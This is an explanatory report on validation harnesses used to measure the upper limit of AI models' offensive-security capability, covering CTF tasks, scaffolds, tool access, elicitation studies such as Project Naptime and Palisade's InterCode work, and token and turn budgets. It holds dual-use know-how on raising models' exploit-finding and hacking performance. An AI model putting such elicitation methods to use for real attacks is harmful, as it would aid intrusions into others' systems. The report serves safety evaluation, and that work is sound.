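# Validation harnesses for measuring the upper limit of AI models' offensive-security capability

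## What a validation harness is and what its scores mean

A validation harness is the setup testers use to measure how well an AI model can attack computer systems. A language model by itself only takes in and returns text, so to find out whether it can break into anything, testers have to connect it to tools, give it a target, limit how long it may run, and check whether the attack worked. Those choices can change a score as much as switching models does. AI developers consult the scores when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards to put on it. Governments have also taken an interest. In August 2026, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced US models, as Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026).

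A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how someone has configured it, that lets an outsider do something the system should forbid. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw. Many flaws let an attacker crash a program without gaining control of it, and getting from the crash to control may take far more skill than finding the flaw did. Known flaws have a public description and usually a fix. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker has not yet learned about, so no fix exists. Zero-days are scarce enough that a single one can sell for $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, finds that nearly every member firm treats the ability to discover zero-days as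 a major danger threshold.

Tests of attack skill mostly use formats from human training. A capture-the-flag task, or CTF, is a security puzzle with a hidden string, the flag, that only someone who has solved the puzzle should be able to produce. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for attack and defence exercises, in which the attacker has to work from one machine to the next. Neither fully reproduces a real attack, because a CTF specifies exactly what to look for and, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, models in cyber ranges face no defenders.

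### One attempt, from task to score

According to *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl et al., 2025), a typical CTF task consists of a description and some starter files, which the model has to analyse before it submits a flag. A very easy task might consist of a text file full of gibberish and an instruction to recover the flag inside it.

The harness starts a fresh, isolated computer and copies the file onto it. It then assembles the first message to the model, which contains the task text, a list of tools (say, a command line and a "submit" function) and the format for calling them. The model replies with text that includes a tool call, in this case a request to print the contents of the file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold, which is the agent-side software around the model, extracts the request, runs the command on the isolated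 computer and captures the output. The scaffold adds this output, called the observation, to the record of the attempt and sends the record back to the model. One round of model output, tool call and result is a turn. On the next turn, the model may recognise the file's garbled contents as a standard encoding and ask to run a few lines of code to decode them. The observation then contains a readable string in the right format. The model submits the string, and the harness compares it with the stored answer and records a match.

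Testers call this kind of automatic check an oracle. This one checks only the submitted string, so an attempt that decodes the file but runs out of turns before submitting scores zero, the same as an attempt that never opened the file.

Wei and colleagues write the procedure as two nested loops. The inner loop repeats turns until the model solves the task or reaches a turn limit. The outer loop wipes the agent's memory and starts over, up to a maximum number of attempts. Their defaults were 20 turns and 12 attempts per task. Other harnesses are much more elaborate, though the exploit-writing tests run by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, still use the same loop as the toy example. Anthropic gives the model a flawed build of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, along with the patch that fixes the flaw. It allows 300 turns and scores the result automatically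 against a list of 16 capabilities, with no human or AI judge.

### What people mean by "harness"

"Validation harness" is not a standard term, and sources disagree about the related terms "harness" and "scaffold". Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) write in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that the harness "has no settled definition". They use the word for the whole software layer between a model and its surroundings, excluding the target of the work, and divide that layer into eight components, including planning, memory, tool interfaces, sandboxing and permissions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) defines the scaffold as what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness as the loop that runs the model, but notes that many products call everything except the model a harness.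 Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats "agent harness" and "scaffold" as synonyms and uses "evaluation harness" for the infrastructure that runs and grades tests.

Security companies use the word "harness" differently. In CyberScoop's *Forget the model*, it means the in-house platform that turns a general-purpose model into a security product. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has built a "vulnerability harness" for finding flaws in code, where "validate" means having a second agent try to disprove what the first one reported. This checks the finding but does not measure the model. In January 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, was still asking the public in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* which common terms needed a definition.

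From here on, "validation harness" means everything around the model in a test: the agent software, the budget, the target environment and the success checks. The scaffold is the agent-side part of the harness, made up of the loop, prompts, tools and memory that let a model act over many steps. This definition includes the target because changing the target or the success checks can move a score as much as changing the tools can. Gertler and colleagues leave the target out.

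Fuzzing means giving a program large numbers of machine-made inputs until something breaks, and a fuzzing harness is the small program that feeds those inputs to the code. It is different from a validation harness, but a model might well write a fuzzing harness during a security task, in which case the fuzzing harness sits inside the validation harness.

### The capability ceiling

Let p(m, h, b, x) be the probability that model m solves task x under harness h and budget b. The budget is strictly part of the harness, but it has its own variable because testers often vary it alone. The task x fixes the target and the goal, so nobody can raise p by switching to an easier target.

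Now set some limits: a collection H of permitted harnesses and a largest permitted budget B. The capability ceiling of the model on the task is the best value available inside those limits:

C(m, x) = the maximum of p(m, h, b, x) over every h in H and every b up to B.

No evaluator can try every harness in H. An evaluator tries a few, h₁ to hₙ, at budgets b₁ to bₙ. The best of those few cannot beat the best of the whole collection, so

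max over i of p(m, hᵢ, bᵢ, x) ≤ C(m, x).

This is why people call a capability score a lower bound. The argument needs no theory of how models work, only the fact that the harnesses somebody tried are a subset of the harnesses somebody could have tried. It is also silent about the size of the gap. Better harnesses push the left-hand side up, and nothing on the left-hand side shows how much further there is to go. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, put the asymmetry in plain terms: a success establishes conclusively that the capability is there, while a failure is not strong evidence that it is missing, because no principled method exists for telling when elicitation has reached its best. (Elicitation is deliberate work to bring out the best performance a model can give; under-elicitation is a result below what the model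 can do because the harness held it back.)

Evaluators have to estimate p from a limited number of attempts, such as three successes in ten. If they try many harnesses and report only the highest success rate, luck can push that rate above the true one. Most published scores are also averages over many tasks, which tend to fall further below the ceiling than single-task scores. Suppose one harness gives a model a 90% chance of success on a code-reading task and 10% on a network task, and another harness gives the reverse. Each harness averages 50%, but an attacker who picks the better one for each task has a 90% chance on both.

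False successes do more damage than either, because they can break the inequality by pushing the measured success rate above the ceiling. If the true success rate is p and the oracle passes a failed attempt with probability f, the measured rate is p + (1 − p)f. With a p of 10%, a ceiling of 15% and an f of 20%, the harness reports 28%, nearly double what the model could achieve under any permitted harness. Wrongly rejecting real successes is less harmful because it only lowers the score, which remains a lower bound on the ceiling. That guarantee is lost if the oracle accepts, for example, a flag the model copied from a blog.

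The collection H also needs a boundary, because a harness with the flag written into its prompt would give almost any model a perfect score. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes a less extreme case. Its pipeline combined a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, with pattern-matching rules, a hand-made collection of exploits and an automatic memory-error check. The pipeline found 9 of 9 planted flaws. Without the hand-made parts, the same model found none that a crash could confirm, and two by the looser test of citing the right line of source code. Whether 9 of 9 can be treated as a result about the model depends on whether H includes harnesses that already contain most of the answer. Wei and colleagues set their boundary by ruling out all outside help, so that any improvement had to come from the model, its environment and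 a fixed amount of computing.

A common way to set the limits is to consider what a real attacker would do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims for the score a model would reach if it were enhanced about as much as a motivated bad actor would enhance it, but acknowledges that further improvement is always possible and that nobody knows how much effort is enough. The ceiling is therefore exactly defined only for a given H and B. Choosing them is a judgement, and a score reported without them is incomplete.

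### Who needs the ceiling, and who doesn't

A harness should measure the most a model can do because an underestimate may come to light only after release. The Frontier Model Forum describes two dangers that most developers' safety policies cover: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that can run a whole attack with no human involved. Developers often test for these before applying any safeguards, to see the most the model can do, then again with safeguards on, and once more close to deployment. If the score on the first test is too low, the later safeguards may be weaker than they should be, and someone may discover a better technique after the model has been released.

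Attackers have good reason to look for that technique and may need few resources to find it. Wei and colleagues improved an agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a high-school competition, by more than 40% relative to its starting score, using computing equivalent to eight hours on one high-end chip. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that five weeks of deliberate work raised the best score on the same benchmark from about 40% to 92%. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can rule out misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at eliciting the model's capabilities. They think this is feasible when the attackers are amateurs but doubtful when they are states.

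The usual remedy is to treat the score as a lower bound on the model's capability and add a safety margin, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. That seems right, but the margin is a guess about how far the model's capability exceeds the score, and the score doesn't measure that difference.

The ceiling also depends on who the attacker is. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), matches elicitation to the skill, knowledge and computing power of different kinds of malicious actor. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, likewise focuses on what a model would enable a particular actor to accomplish. In the notation above, each actor has their own H and B. A novice's permitted harnesses are roughly a subset of a state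 agency's, so the novice's ceiling can't be higher.

For many purposes, the ceiling is the wrong thing to measure. A company choosing a model for its own security team wants p at the harness and budget it will actually use. The security firm Tenable runs each new model through its in-house harness and looks at where the results get better or worse, its product chief told CyberScoop. Reliability also matters more here. An attacker may need only one success, but Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate per attempt will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, which is poor for a tool that people depend on daily. A feature of a harness can also be a defect for one purpose and not for another. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a tight limit on how much text an agent may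 process. The limit invalidates a test presented as a measure of general attack ability. It is acceptable in a test of one fixed combination of model, scaffold and budget, though the result may not carry over to other settings.

### What a failed attempt tells you

In a harder version of the earlier CTF, the starter file is a compiled program that prints the flag only when it receives the right input. The model gets 20 turns but doesn't find the flag, so the harness records a zero.

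The model may have misunderstood the program's logic and would have done so under any harness. The isolated computer may have had no disassembler, the standard tool for turning machine code into a readable form, and no internet connection for downloading one. The model may have worked out the logic but run out of turns halfway through writing a solution, at the end of turn twenty. Or it may have stopped on turn two and declined to help get around a program's checks. All four cases score zero, but only the first, inability, is evidence about the ceiling. In the other three, p is low with this harness and budget but may be high with another permitted pair.

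Reading the transcript, the full record of the attempt, will often separate these. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models, proposes sorting failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures, such as a refusal, a broken tool or a bug that cut off the task instructions, have little to do with underlying capability and need only a small repair. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, have no obvious fix. Trade-offs fall in between, because a repair for one task may hurt performance on another. Running out of budget can belong to any of these groups. It is spurious if the limit was set wrongly, a trade-off if the model checks every step too carefully, and real if the model misjudges in unpredictable ways how much of the budget an approach will use. METR calls the scheme informed guesswork and had not tested whether the groups are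 natural ones.

It also lets evaluators fix a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. The result is still a lower bound if they rerun the task, but counting the run as a success makes it an estimate of what the model probably could do, since nobody has seen the model finish.

These failures are common enough to change results. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own safety tests and found problems including refusals and faults in tool use. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool-use errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. Sometimes the task itself is broken. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores zero over many attempts, the task is most likely broken, and recommends keeping a worked solution for each task to prove that it can be solved. Wei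 and colleagues had to discard 10 of InterCode CTF's 100 tasks as unsolvable, which would otherwise have limited any honest score to 90%.

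## Tools, prompts and planning

The simplest scaffold sends the model a task and scores its reply. *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) compared this with a loop in which the model runs a command, reads the result and tries again. On a set of database queries, OpenAI's GPT-4 solved 9.1% of the tasks in a single reply and 73.7% with up to ten turns. On command-line tasks, its score rose from 34.0% to 48.5%. The loop had a slightly unfair advantage, because the harness ended an attempt as soon as the answer was right, so the model never had to judge whether it had finished. But Yang and colleagues also saw in the logs that models used later turns to look up missing information and correct failed commands, which a single reply doesn't allow.

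The other parts of a scaffold refine this loop. Each one removes a particular kind of failure, and some of them bring new kinds.

### What the model can run, see and remember

Command access lets a model do things that it can describe but can't carry out reliably in text, such as exact arithmetic on long numbers. It also lets the model test a guess before submitting it. Once a model has one general-purpose tool, a second may add little. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which government institutes from several countries ran two openly released models on InterCode CTF and on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level CTFs. The testers removed either the shell tool or the Python tool but left both programs on the computer. The models then ran Python from the command line, or shell commands from inside Python, and the drop in success was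 too small to be statistically significant. However, on InterCode CTF, removing the Python tool multiplied token use by about 13 for one model and about 120 for the other, so they could have failed many tasks under a tight token limit.

A program that is missing from the computer is harder to work around. For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous capabilities of AI models, installed the programs their agents had tried to call and switched to Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. An agent with an internet connection can sometimes install what it lacks. In the joint exercise, an automated reading of the transcripts flagged failed internet connections in nearly all of the roughly 40 harder InterCode tasks and in very few of the easy ones, usually alongside missing programs. Seah and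 colleagues think such faults may have lowered the scores, but the pattern doesn't prove that the connection was the cause, since a model that is already stuck may look online for help. The harness was clearly at fault in one case, where 4 of 10 attempts failed because a task description gave the wrong name for a file.

The scaffold also limits how much of a command's output the model sees. This stops one long file from filling the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, but a limit that is too low may cut off the line the model needs. The basic InterCode scaffold cut every output to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. Turtayev and colleagues raised this to 3,500 characters and kept a limit only because about 10% of outputs would otherwise have overflowed the window.

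The same basic scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and their results, so earlier findings dropped out of view. Palisade gave its agents their full history. In very long runs, even a large context window fills up. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for cyber tasks, describes tests with a 262,144-token window and automatic context compaction at 90% of that limit. Keeping more history doesn't prevent every memory problem. Yang and colleagues found that success levelled off in later turns, as models repeated old commands and lost track of which results mattered. In the joint exercise, one model made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 28.9% of its attempts.

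The scaffold has to find the command in the model's reply before it can run anything. A model may choose the right command and still fail because it puts a comment in the wrong place or names a tool that doesn't exist. One of the two models in the joint exercise called a nonexistent tool in 33% of its attempts, and the other did so in 2%. Some model providers offer "structured output", which prevents many of these errors by forcing the reply into fixed fields.

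A scaffold that waits for each command to finish can get stuck on programs that stay open for more input, such as text editors and debuggers. EnIGMA, an agent that Abramovich and colleagues published in September 2024, has interactive tools for such programs. Turtayev and colleagues banned interactive programs, and their agents edited files with ordinary commands instead.

### Thinking before acting

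Many scaffolds tell the model to reason before it acts. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, introduced the best-known version. At turn t, an agent sees the context

c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

the list of its observations o and actions a so far, and chooses its next action from a set A. ReAct enlarges that set to A ∪ L, where L is all possible text. A piece of text from L, called a thought, changes nothing outside the model and brings back no observation. The scaffold simply adds it to the context, and the next action can build on it.

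Adding thoughts to actions, as ReAct does, helps agents that fail to use facts they have already observed. In a text-based household game, an agent without thoughts kept trying to take a pepper shaker from a sink, even though its earlier observations showed that the sink didn't contain one. On other tests the benefit was small. With Google's PaLM model, adding thoughts raised accuracy from 25.7% to 27.4% on a question-answering test and from 58.9% to 60.9% on a fact-checking test. Yao and colleagues also noticed a failure peculiar to ReAct, in which the model keeps repeating the same thought and action.

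A separate planning step is meant to keep agents from rushing into their first idea. In Plan & Solve, the model writes a plan and then carries it out, but it may write the plan before it has seen much. Yang and colleagues compared Plan & Solve with ReAct and plain retrying on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and the results depended heavily on the type of task. On database queries, ReAct solved 58.7%, Plan & Solve 49.1% and plain retrying 47.3%. On command-line tasks, plain retrying solved 46.5%, Plan & Solve 28.0% and ReAct 20.5%. Only the retrying agent had a harness that stopped it at the right answer, so its lead on command-line tasks may be due more to stopping at the right time than to better reasoning.

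It is also unclear why ReAct works when it does. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traces its success in the household game to the worked examples in the prompt, which closely resembled the test tasks. Even swapping in synonyms hurt performance. In the joint exercise, extra instructions to reason step by step had no significant effect, and the plain prompt had the highest average for both models on both sets of tasks. One possible reason is that newer models reason without being asked.

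### Project Naptime

The effect of these choices on a published score became clear in June 2024. Two months earlier, Meta had released *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), a test suite that includes small, computer-generated programs, each with a planted flaw. The generator also produces an input that triggers each flaw, so every task has a solution. In the buffer overflow tests, the model has to overfill a region of memory so that the excess data changes a neighbouring value. It gets half credit for causing the overflow and full credit for producing the right value. In the memory corruption tests, it gets credit for crashing the program. Models did badly on both, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models were unlikely to disrupt attack or defence in their current state.

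Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability-hunting team Project Zero, thought the test was at fault. The model received a whole source file and had to give a single answer in a fixed format, with no accompanying reasoning. It couldn't run the program or test inputs. Human researchers work by repeatedly guessing and checking, so Glazunov and Brand built Project Naptime, a scaffold that let the model do the same. With Naptime, the model could reason at length and use four tools: a code browser for looking up parts of the program, Python for calculations and for building inputs, a debugger for pausing the program and inspecting its state, and a reporter for submitting a solution to an automatic check or giving up. The model had up to 20 separate attempts of up to 16 steps each, and only one attempt had to succeed.

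OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo raised the best score from 5% to 100% on the buffer overflow tests and from 24% to 76% on the memory corruption tests. The old 24% was the best score of any model in Meta's own tests, where GPT-4 Turbo had scored 16%. Glazunov and Brand also reran the original test and published intermediate results, which show where GPT-4 Turbo's gains came from.

| GPT-4 Turbo | Buffer overflow | Memory corruption | Memory corruption, easy crash removed |
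|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 1 attempt | 2% | 16% | 12% |
| Original prompt and better crash detector, 1 attempt | – | 32% | 26% |
| Original prompt, 20 attempts (with detector for memory corruption) | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 71% | 36% | 32% |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 100% | 76% | 55% |

Most of the gain on buffer overflows came from the tools and the space to reason, which raised the result of a single attempt from 2% to 71%. Twenty attempts with the original prompt reached only 20%, and each of those solutions earned half credit.

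In the memory corruption tests, most of GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt gain came before it got any new tools. Glazunov and Brand first added AddressSanitizer, which makes a program stop visibly at memory errors that might otherwise go unnoticed. The score doubled from 16% to 32% with the same prompt, because the old check had missed errors that the model's inputs caused. The Naptime tools then added only four points in a single attempt. They helped more over 20 attempts, when the score reached 76% with Naptime and 42% without it.

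The 76% score was inflated because many of the generated programs contained a check that crashed on an unexpected character, which the models could trigger without finding the planted flaw. With the check removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score fell to 55%, and the best result was 58%, from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both scores are still well above what the original prompt achieved, but the often-quoted rise from 24% to 76% came from a better crash detector, more attempts and this accidental shortcut as well as a better scaffold.

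Weaker models gained much less from Naptime. On buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 21% in 20 attempts with it and 19% without it. Another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, scored 26% with Naptime when the prompt didn't mention a vulnerability, and 72% after Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling it to find and exploit one. Using a prompt that is clear enough for one model may therefore lead evaluators to badly underestimate another model's capability.

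Glazunov and Brand didn't conclude from the results that models could replace human researchers. The test programs always contain a flaw, and it is always clear how the model's input enters them, but much of the work in real software is deciding where to look.

### Palisade's InterCode study

Turtayev and colleagues tried to repeat on InterCode CTF what Naptime had done on Meta's tests. They began with the basic scaffold, with ten turns, five remembered exchanges and 500-character observations. They then made the changes to history, observation length, output format and installed programs described above, and raised the turn limit to 12 because agents were finding flags but running out of turns before submitting them. With these changes in place, they tried Plan & Solve, then ReAct, which solved 83% of the tasks with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Tree of Thoughts, which explores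 several candidate actions at each step and keeps the most promising, did no better than their final design.

That design, ReAct&Plan, uses GPT-4o for thoughts and actions over 30 turns. A stronger model, o1-preview, writes a plan before turn 12. With five attempts per task, the design solved 81 of 85 tasks (95%). The paper compares this with three earlier results: 29% from Google DeepMind, 40% from the InterCode team and 72% from EnIGMA.

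These four numbers reflect differences in models and task sets as well as scaffolds. DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 on 81 tasks, while InterCode tested GPT-4 on all 100. EnIGMA's 72% was also out of 100. Palisade excluded 15 tasks, most of them because they needed internet resources that were no longer available. If those 15 counted as failures, Palisade's score would be 81%, only nine points above EnIGMA's.

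A cleaner comparison uses GPT-4o throughout. With the basic scaffold, it solved 26 of the 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 (50%) within ten attempts. With the improved scaffold, and GPT-4o also writing the plans, it solved 79 (92%) within five. The tasks and model were the same, and the improved agent had half as many attempts, so much of the difference must come from the scaffold and the longer turn limit.

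Turtayev and colleagues then changed one feature of the final agent at a time, a procedure called an ablation study.

| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved, of 85 |
|---|---|
| None | 81 |
| Smaller model (GPT-4o-mini) for thoughts and actions | 71 |
| InterCode's command parsing instead of structured output | 73 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 |
| No planning step | 78 |
| No extra packages installed | 78 |
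| Commands limited to 10 seconds instead of 5 minutes | 78 |
| Plans from GPT-4o instead of o1-preview | 79 |

Apart from the choice of model, the output format made the most difference. Most of the other changes reduced the number of tasks solved by two to four, losses small enough that some could be due to chance. These features may still matter, because an agent with five attempts and 30 turns has plenty of opportunity to make up for one missing part. It might do much worse if several were missing at once.

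Turtayev and colleagues call ReAct their most significant improvement, but the ablation study doesn't include a run without it. The study also doesn't restore the short observations or the five-exchange memory. The evidence for ReAct is that it beat Plan & Solve and Tree of Thoughts, which is weaker evidence than a test with the thoughts removed would give.

The high scores also made the team suspect contamination, meaning the models had seen the tasks or their answers during training. An agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo had sometimes offered flags from unrelated tasks when stuck. To check, the team told an agent to submit flags without solving the tasks. It got nine right, seven of them within two turns, which the team attributed to those tasks being straightforward. In another run, the agent used a different task's website address and returned that task's flag. Turtayev and colleagues concluded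 that the training data probably included part of the set, but they couldn't determine how much.

Nine remembered flags would not explain the 36-task gap between GPT-4o's two scores, especially since both scores come from the same model. But the check only looked for remembered flags, and a model might also remember how to solve a task. A better scaffold would give it more chance to use that memory. The better scaffold probably did improve GPT-4o's performance, but the 92% may overstate how well it would do on tasks it had never seen.

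### Elicitation by open competition

Because one team's best scaffold depends on that team's ideas, Palisade opened the search for better scaffolds to outsiders in March 2025, when it ran AI tracks at two CTF competitions with the training company Hack The Box. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* gives the results. The first event had 20 tasks in cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), all of which an agent could solve on its own computer. Palisade used trials of its own ReAct&Plan agent to set the difficulty at a level where it expected an AI to solve about half of the tasks.

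ReAct&Plan solved 14, but four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four was a custom system that took about 500 hours to develop. For another, a single participant spent 17 hours adapting EnIGMA and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Much of that time went into prompts that stopped the model from guessing flags, made it inspect the task before choosing a strategy and recommended tools it could use easily. A third was Claude Code, nearly unmodified, with a prompt for solving CTFs.

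Several agents solved 19 of the first event's 20 tasks, so its results can't show whether the other 483 hours made a difference. The second event, a week later, had 62 more varied tasks, of which the 500-hour system solved 20 and the off-the-shelf agent solved 5. According to Palisade, about two thirds of the tasks required the agent to interact with remote machines, which its harness wasn't designed to do. Roughly 21 tasks didn't require this, so the limitation can account for most of the failures but not all. The score of 5 out of 62 would have been a badly misleading measure of what the underlying model could do.

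The competitions didn't hold the model constant, either. Claude Code runs on Anthropic's models and the published version of ReAct&Plan on OpenAI's, so the scaffolds alone don't explain the difference between 19 and 14. The first event does show that a tester with only ReAct&Plan would have underestimated the best available performance by a quarter, and that $7,500 in prize money was enough to reveal this gap. Attracting the right people was harder. Palisade invited nine start-ups that sell offensive AI, and none accepted, although one start-up entered on its own initiative.

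### How to tune a scaffold without inflating the score

Elicitation can also overfit, because a team that keeps adjusting its scaffold until the score goes up may end up with one that suits only the tasks used for tuning.

Part of the problem is luck. Suppose a team tries ten variants of a scaffold on 85 tasks, and every variant gives the model a 50% chance of solving each task. The ten scores will scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 85), or about 5.4 percentage points. The highest of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above 50%, so the team can expect its best variant to score about 58%. With only 20 tasks, the figure would be about 67%. On new tasks, the winning variant would be expected to score 50%.

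The rest comes from tailoring the agent to the test tasks. If a developer reads the failed attempts and installs an unusual program that one puzzle needs, the agent's score on that puzzle improves, but it may not do any better on others. Turtayev and colleagues chose improvements using logs from the same tasks on which they reported their score. Their agent did recover 81 flags, but its 95% score is not a good prediction of how it would do on new CTFs, even easy ones. The same design's competition results, 14 of 20 and 2 of 62, can't measure how much that score is inflated, because the competition tasks were harder and many needed remote machines.

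UK AISI has a checklist for elicitation experiments that deals with these problems. The testers first measure a baseline with an unimproved setup, so that they can compare every later change against it. They choose their type of analysis and run a small pilot, which can expose a broken tool before the full experiment. They look for glaring failures, fix them, check that the model is using its tools properly and work through the prompting techniques that might help. They also keep test material from leaking into development. Finally, they record both the changes that helped and those that didn't. UK AISI says this is to save colleagues from repeating failed experiments, but the record also helps anyone reading the score see how widely the testers searched and how many chances they had to get a high score by luck.

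*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) gives more specific advice on separating the tasks. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links the AI institutes of ten governments. It recommends three sets with no overlap: two to five tasks for manual experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score, unseen during tuning. It calls neglecting this separation one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The guidance was written mainly for simpler tests than these, but it says that its practices also apply to many tests of agents. It also advises testers to grade all models in the same way but to let prompts and settings differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. Following that advice would have avoided the 26% figure for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

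Separating tuning tasks from test tasks makes the final score imprecise when there are few tasks. Reserving 20–30% of Palisade's 85 tasks for the final score would provide only 17 to 25. At a true success rate of 50%, the score would then have a standard error of 10 to 12 percentage points, which is too large to detect most of the differences in the ablation table. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more, so a larger benchmark can keep a much bigger share for the final test.

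## Token, turn and time limits

Every harness needs a rule for ending an attempt, because a model that can't solve a task may otherwise keep trying indefinitely. Testers cap the number of turns, the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), the money spent or the time elapsed, often several at once. Since late 2025, evidence has grown that the usual caps are too low for the strongest models on security tasks. A bigger budget doesn't help every model, though, and some reach their limits without getting any closer to a solution.

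### What each limit counts

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tests exploit-writing against Chrome's V8 engine, caps each attempt at 300 turns. Lee and Brumley argue that a turn is the same unit of effort for every model, whereas results under money or time limits also depend on the provider's business terms. A money cap penalises a model whose provider charges more per token, and prices varied about tenfold across their group of models. A time limit penalises a model whose provider is slow on the day of the test.

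Lee and Brumley cite *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) as an example of a harmful time limit. Agents had two hours to turn each of 898 known flaws into a working exploit, and the average number of calls to the model ranged from 54 per task for Claude Opus 4.7 to 444 for GPT-5.4. The time limit can't explain most of this roughly eightfold spread, although Lee and Brumley blame it. Opus 4.7 spent only 14 minutes on an average task, because it often decided early that a flaw was unexploitable and stopped. Calls per minute are a better guide to speed. GPT-5.5 made about 5.4 a minute and GLM-5.1, the slowest, made about 2.1. GLM-5.1 was short of time, running for 118 of its 120 minutes on average, but its speed disadvantage was only two- to threefold.

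Turns aren't a constant unit either. A model may think for a few hundred tokens before a tool call or for many thousands, and one script can do the work of ten commands, so a turn cap favours models that do more in each turn. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) instead capped spending at $2.10 per attempt on the Cybench puzzles. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an openly released model, averaged 145 tool calls and GPT-5.5 averaged 21, yet running the benchmark cost about the same for both ($49 and $42). Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 24 calls and cost $95. A cap of 50 turns would have limited DeepSeek and hardly affected the other two, while a tight spending cap would have limited Opus most.

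A token cap penalises wordy models. It also runs out faster than people tend to expect, because the model re-reads the whole record on every turn, and a total-token budget counts that text each time. Suppose every turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record. On turn t the model processes about 1,000t tokens, so T turns use about

1,000 × T(T + 1)/2 tokens.

An attempt of 100 turns would use 5 million tokens, and one of 300 turns would use 45 million. Because tripling the turns multiplies the token count by nine, a budget of 50 million tokens allows only slightly more than three times as many turns as a budget of 5 million.

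No single limit is neutral. Money is the natural limit for testing what an attacker with a given budget could do. Token limits are easier to compare from year to year because prices keep changing. A time limit makes sense mainly when the real task has a deadline. Whichever limit testers choose, they can set the others too high to matter and still record tokens, turns, time and money, as Lee and Brumley do with cost and time.

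### Context compaction

In the example above, a model with a 200,000-token context window would fill it after 200 turns, having used about 20 million tokens in total. It couldn't use all of a 50-million-token budget in one attempt.

Context compaction gets around this. When the record passes a threshold length, the model summarizes the earlier turns and the scaffold replaces those turns with the summary, which frees space for the attempt to continue. Kassianik and colleagues set the threshold at 90% of the context window and used the model provider's own compaction system where one was available. Compaction also saves tokens, since the model has less to re-read. If the scaffold compacts the 300-turn example at 130,000 tokens and each summary takes up 10,000, the total falls from 45 million to about 19 million.

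A summary can leave out something that matters later, such as a memory address or a password that didn't look useful at the time. The model must then find it again or fail. Poor summaries are therefore one possible reason a model stops improving at large budgets, along with the model's own limits. In ExploitBench, managing the context saved time and money for models with large windows but didn't seem to add new capabilities, although 300 turns is short compared with more recent tests.

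### The AISI and Irregular experiment

For years, most models gained little from extra budget, as testers assumed, because they recovered badly from mistakes and soon stopped making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, presents evidence that this had changed, from an experiment by AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security risks of AI models.

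AISI and Irregular each ran some of their private security tasks on leading models released up to and including November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular did something similar. Older and newer models both solved more tasks with the larger budgets, but the newer ones gained more and kept gaining for longer. AISI concluded that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow.

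Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded them as beyond the models' ability. Across all tasks, the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points.

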